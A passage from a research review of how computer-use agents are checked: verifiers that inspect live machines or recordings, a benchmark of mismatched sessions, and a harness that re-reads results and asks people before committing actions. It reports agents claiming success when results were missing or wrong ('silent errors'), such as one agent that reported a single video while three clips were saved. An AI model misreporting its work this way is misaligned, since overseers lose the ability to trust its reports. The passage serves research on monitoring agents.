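All three verifiers with access to the live machine were better at judging completion. But A and B were much worse at judging safety than a model that looked at every screenshot, because they often didn't look for the right things. SCOUT's F1 for unsafe runs fell to 53.1% when it had to write the checklists and inspect the machine in a single prompt instead of in separate stages.

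SCOUT's six-point lead over the verifier given all the screenshots is less certain, because the two judged different runs of the agent. However, the other verifier used about 2.8 times as many tokens as SCOUT.

Sun and colleagues measured more directly what reading files and databases adds. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs from the screen alone. With access to stored data as well, it reached a verdict on 82%, and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 90.5%, counting undecided runs as failures. It wrongly accepted three failed runs in each condition.

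In one case, an agent had to record a single video and reported that it had done so. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found three new clips in the phone's media database. The next table shows how often each method accepted a failed run as a success in three live environments.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (Linux desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
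| Model that sees the final screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Checking program written by a model | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

The checking programs could read stored data, yet they did little better than checks based on the final screenshot. Sun and colleagues explain that a program written without first exploring the application can look for the data in the wrong place. VeriCUA explores the application first, and it gives no verdict if the evidence is insufficient, which happened in 18% to 30% of the runs. Its error rate on OSWorld may be overstated, because it accepted 28 runs that the benchmark's own evaluator had marked as failures, and the evaluator was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

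On AndroidWorld, a check with VeriCUA took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens per run, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for a checking program. The VeriCUA check is reasonable to run once at the end of a task, but slow to run after every keystroke.

### Judging a recording

A reviewer who gets the case a week later may no longer have access to the machine as the agent left it, but VeriCUA can also work from recordings. On a set of web tasks, it could settle 33% of the cases from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had recorded accessibility trees. Its accuracy was 80% either way, because for the cases it couldn't settle it used an initial judgment based on the last few frames. Recording the trees would still help a reviewer who wants evidence for each verdict.

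Abrich trained a small model to detect failures from the first and last frames of desktop sessions. In four applications that were not in its training data, it caught 52% of the failures. Abrich attributes the rest, about 45% of the total by the paper's count, to errors in files, mail folders or settings that the frames could not show.

Models can overlook evidence even when it is in the recording. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of similar instructions that people wrote and then recorded themselves carrying out. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a session that looks complete but doesn't fulfil the request. The test contains 1,373 combinations of an instruction and a recording, with a median of 121 steps. The models receive screenshots and action logs, but no files or databases.

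On the 528 harder combinations, GPT-5.5 did best when it could search the recording with tools. It accepted 71.8% of the successful sessions and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, for an average of 80.9%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70.4% compared with 77.6% when it received the recording in a single request. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

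One mismatched session included a message posted to the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the session and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Claude needed to compare the channel with the one in the instruction, and more access to the machine would probably not have helped. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the sessions successful, including the mismatched ones. A read-back therefore needs an expected value, such as the channel name, not just a question about whether the agent posted the message.

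### Checking only the actions that commit a change

Checks can also raise false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly rejects a correct step with probability ε, and these errors are independent. Over T steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 5% and a check after each of 25 steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 72%. Abrich therefore recommends checking only the actions that commit a change, such as submitting a form or sending a message. Abrich estimates that a typical office task has one to three of these. With two checks, the probability falls to about 10%.

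Abrich tested this with CommitJIT, a program that runs between the agent and the software. The main measure is silent errors, where the agent reports success although the result is missing, wrong or against the rules. In a trial with eight online-shop tasks, checking every step took 59 model calls and left three silent errors, while checking only the committing actions took 11 calls and left one.

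Larger trials compared agents with and without CommitJIT. "Confirmed successes" are runs that were reported as complete and really were correct.

| Test | Runs | Silent errors without → with | Confirmed successes without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| Hospital administration, without the clinics' rules | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
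| Business software | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
| Desktop tasks with a risk of harm | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| Clinical tasks | 12 | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% |

Silent errors fell in every test, but often because CommitJIT stopped and left the decision to a person. It stopped in 45 of the 52 hospital runs and confirmed none of the clinical ones. The business software result is the most encouraging, though 16 runs are too few to rule out chance.

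CommitJIT also enforces rules before an action, so these results don't show how much the read-backs contributed. A comparison of 24 hospital runs gives better evidence of their effect. Reloading one browser tab to check the result cut silent errors from 70.8% to 45.8%, but the check also wrongly rejected five correct runs that had used several tabs, because it looked in the wrong place.

Abrich, who runs the company that develops CommitJIT, has corrected one of its results. The first version of the paper reported that agents without CommitJIT often created duplicate records after a crash, but those agents could not see the page's text. When Abrich repeated the test with the text visible, no agent created a duplicate in 32 runs, with or without CommitJIT. The saved record was on the page before each restarted agent saved again, so looking at the page was a sufficient read-back.

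The approach works only if the harness can recognise a committing action. Ctrl+Enter in an email program is easy to recognise. Typing "Hey Kim" looks ordinary, but it can archive and mute conversations in Gmail if the keyboard focus is wrong. A quick check of the focus before typing would cover this case.

### Side effects, access and causes

A check can change what it examines. Opening an unread email normally marks it as read, and reloading the page after a form submission may submit the form again. VeriCUA reads a phone's clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. On a live machine, it allows only a fixed list of commands that read data. It also compares the stored data it examines before and after the check. SCOUT can click and run any command, so it is safer to use on a copy of the machine. But a copy doesn't protect an online account, because the copy would connect to the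 same account.

Read-backs also need access that a developer may not have. Sun and colleagues had full administrator rights on an emulated phone, which few companies would grant on an employee's device. Abrich's lower levels need only the ordinary interface. CommitJIT records the weakest level it used, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a screen check for a database query. If a check needs a mailbox or database password, the harness can hold a read-only login and give the model only the result.

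The agent may do a read-back before a slow server has stored the record. In that case it should read again after a few seconds and not resubmit the form. A read-back of a sent message usually happens too late to retrieve the message, though the user may learn from it that they need to apologize.

Finally, a correct result doesn't show that the keystroke caused it. If the letter on disk contains the new date, the agent may have saved it with Ctrl+S, or the editor may have done so automatically. The difference may not matter to the user, but it matters to a developer testing whether Ctrl+S works. Reading the file just before and just after the keystroke narrows down the cause. If the input log shows Ctrl+S at 2.40 seconds, the file changed at 2.43 seconds, and the editor saves automatically every ten minutes, the keystroke is the likely cause.

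A stronger test is to restore a copy of the machine from before the keystroke and repeat the session without it. If the file still changes, something else changed it. Restoring an emulated phone took Sun and colleagues about 15 seconds, so the test is practical for debugging, but not for a session that involved other people or online accounts.

### Confirming before the keystroke

If a mistake is cheap to reverse, a read-back afterwards is usually enough. If it isn't, a person should confirm the action before the harness presses the key. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, d the probability that the person would notice, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

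p × d × L > c

Suppose 1% of an agent's orders are wrong, each mistake costs €2,000, and the user would notice 80% of the mistakes if asked. Asking prevents an average of €16 in losses per order, far more than the cost of a minute's attention. For a save that the agent can check and repeat, a mistake costs a few cents, so asking isn't worth it.

By this rule, agents should normally ask before sending a message to someone outside the company, placing an order, permanently deleting something, publishing a page or typing sensitive data into a form. Asking about everything would be counterproductive, because people who see dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading, which lowers d.

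Chen and colleagues tried an automatic version, in which SCOUT evaluated each action before it ran and blocked those it classified as unsafe. With this check, 19.8% of runs were unsafe, compared with 30.2% without SCOUT's feedback. Letting the agent finish, resetting the machine and trying again with SCOUT's criticism lowered the share slightly further, to 17.2%, but resetting the machine can't remove an email from a recipient's inbox.

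Liu and colleagues recommend splitting risky actions into four phases: locate, draft, verify and submit. For an email, the agent finds the right conversation and writes the message without sending it. The harness then reads the recipients, text and attachments from the compose window and shows them to the user. It should show the full address the program will use, because the model may have typed only "Ann".

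The message could change between the user's approval and the keystroke, for example if the agent keeps typing. Just before pressing Ctrl+Enter, the harness should read the fields again, check that the message field has focus, and request the user's approval again if anything is different.
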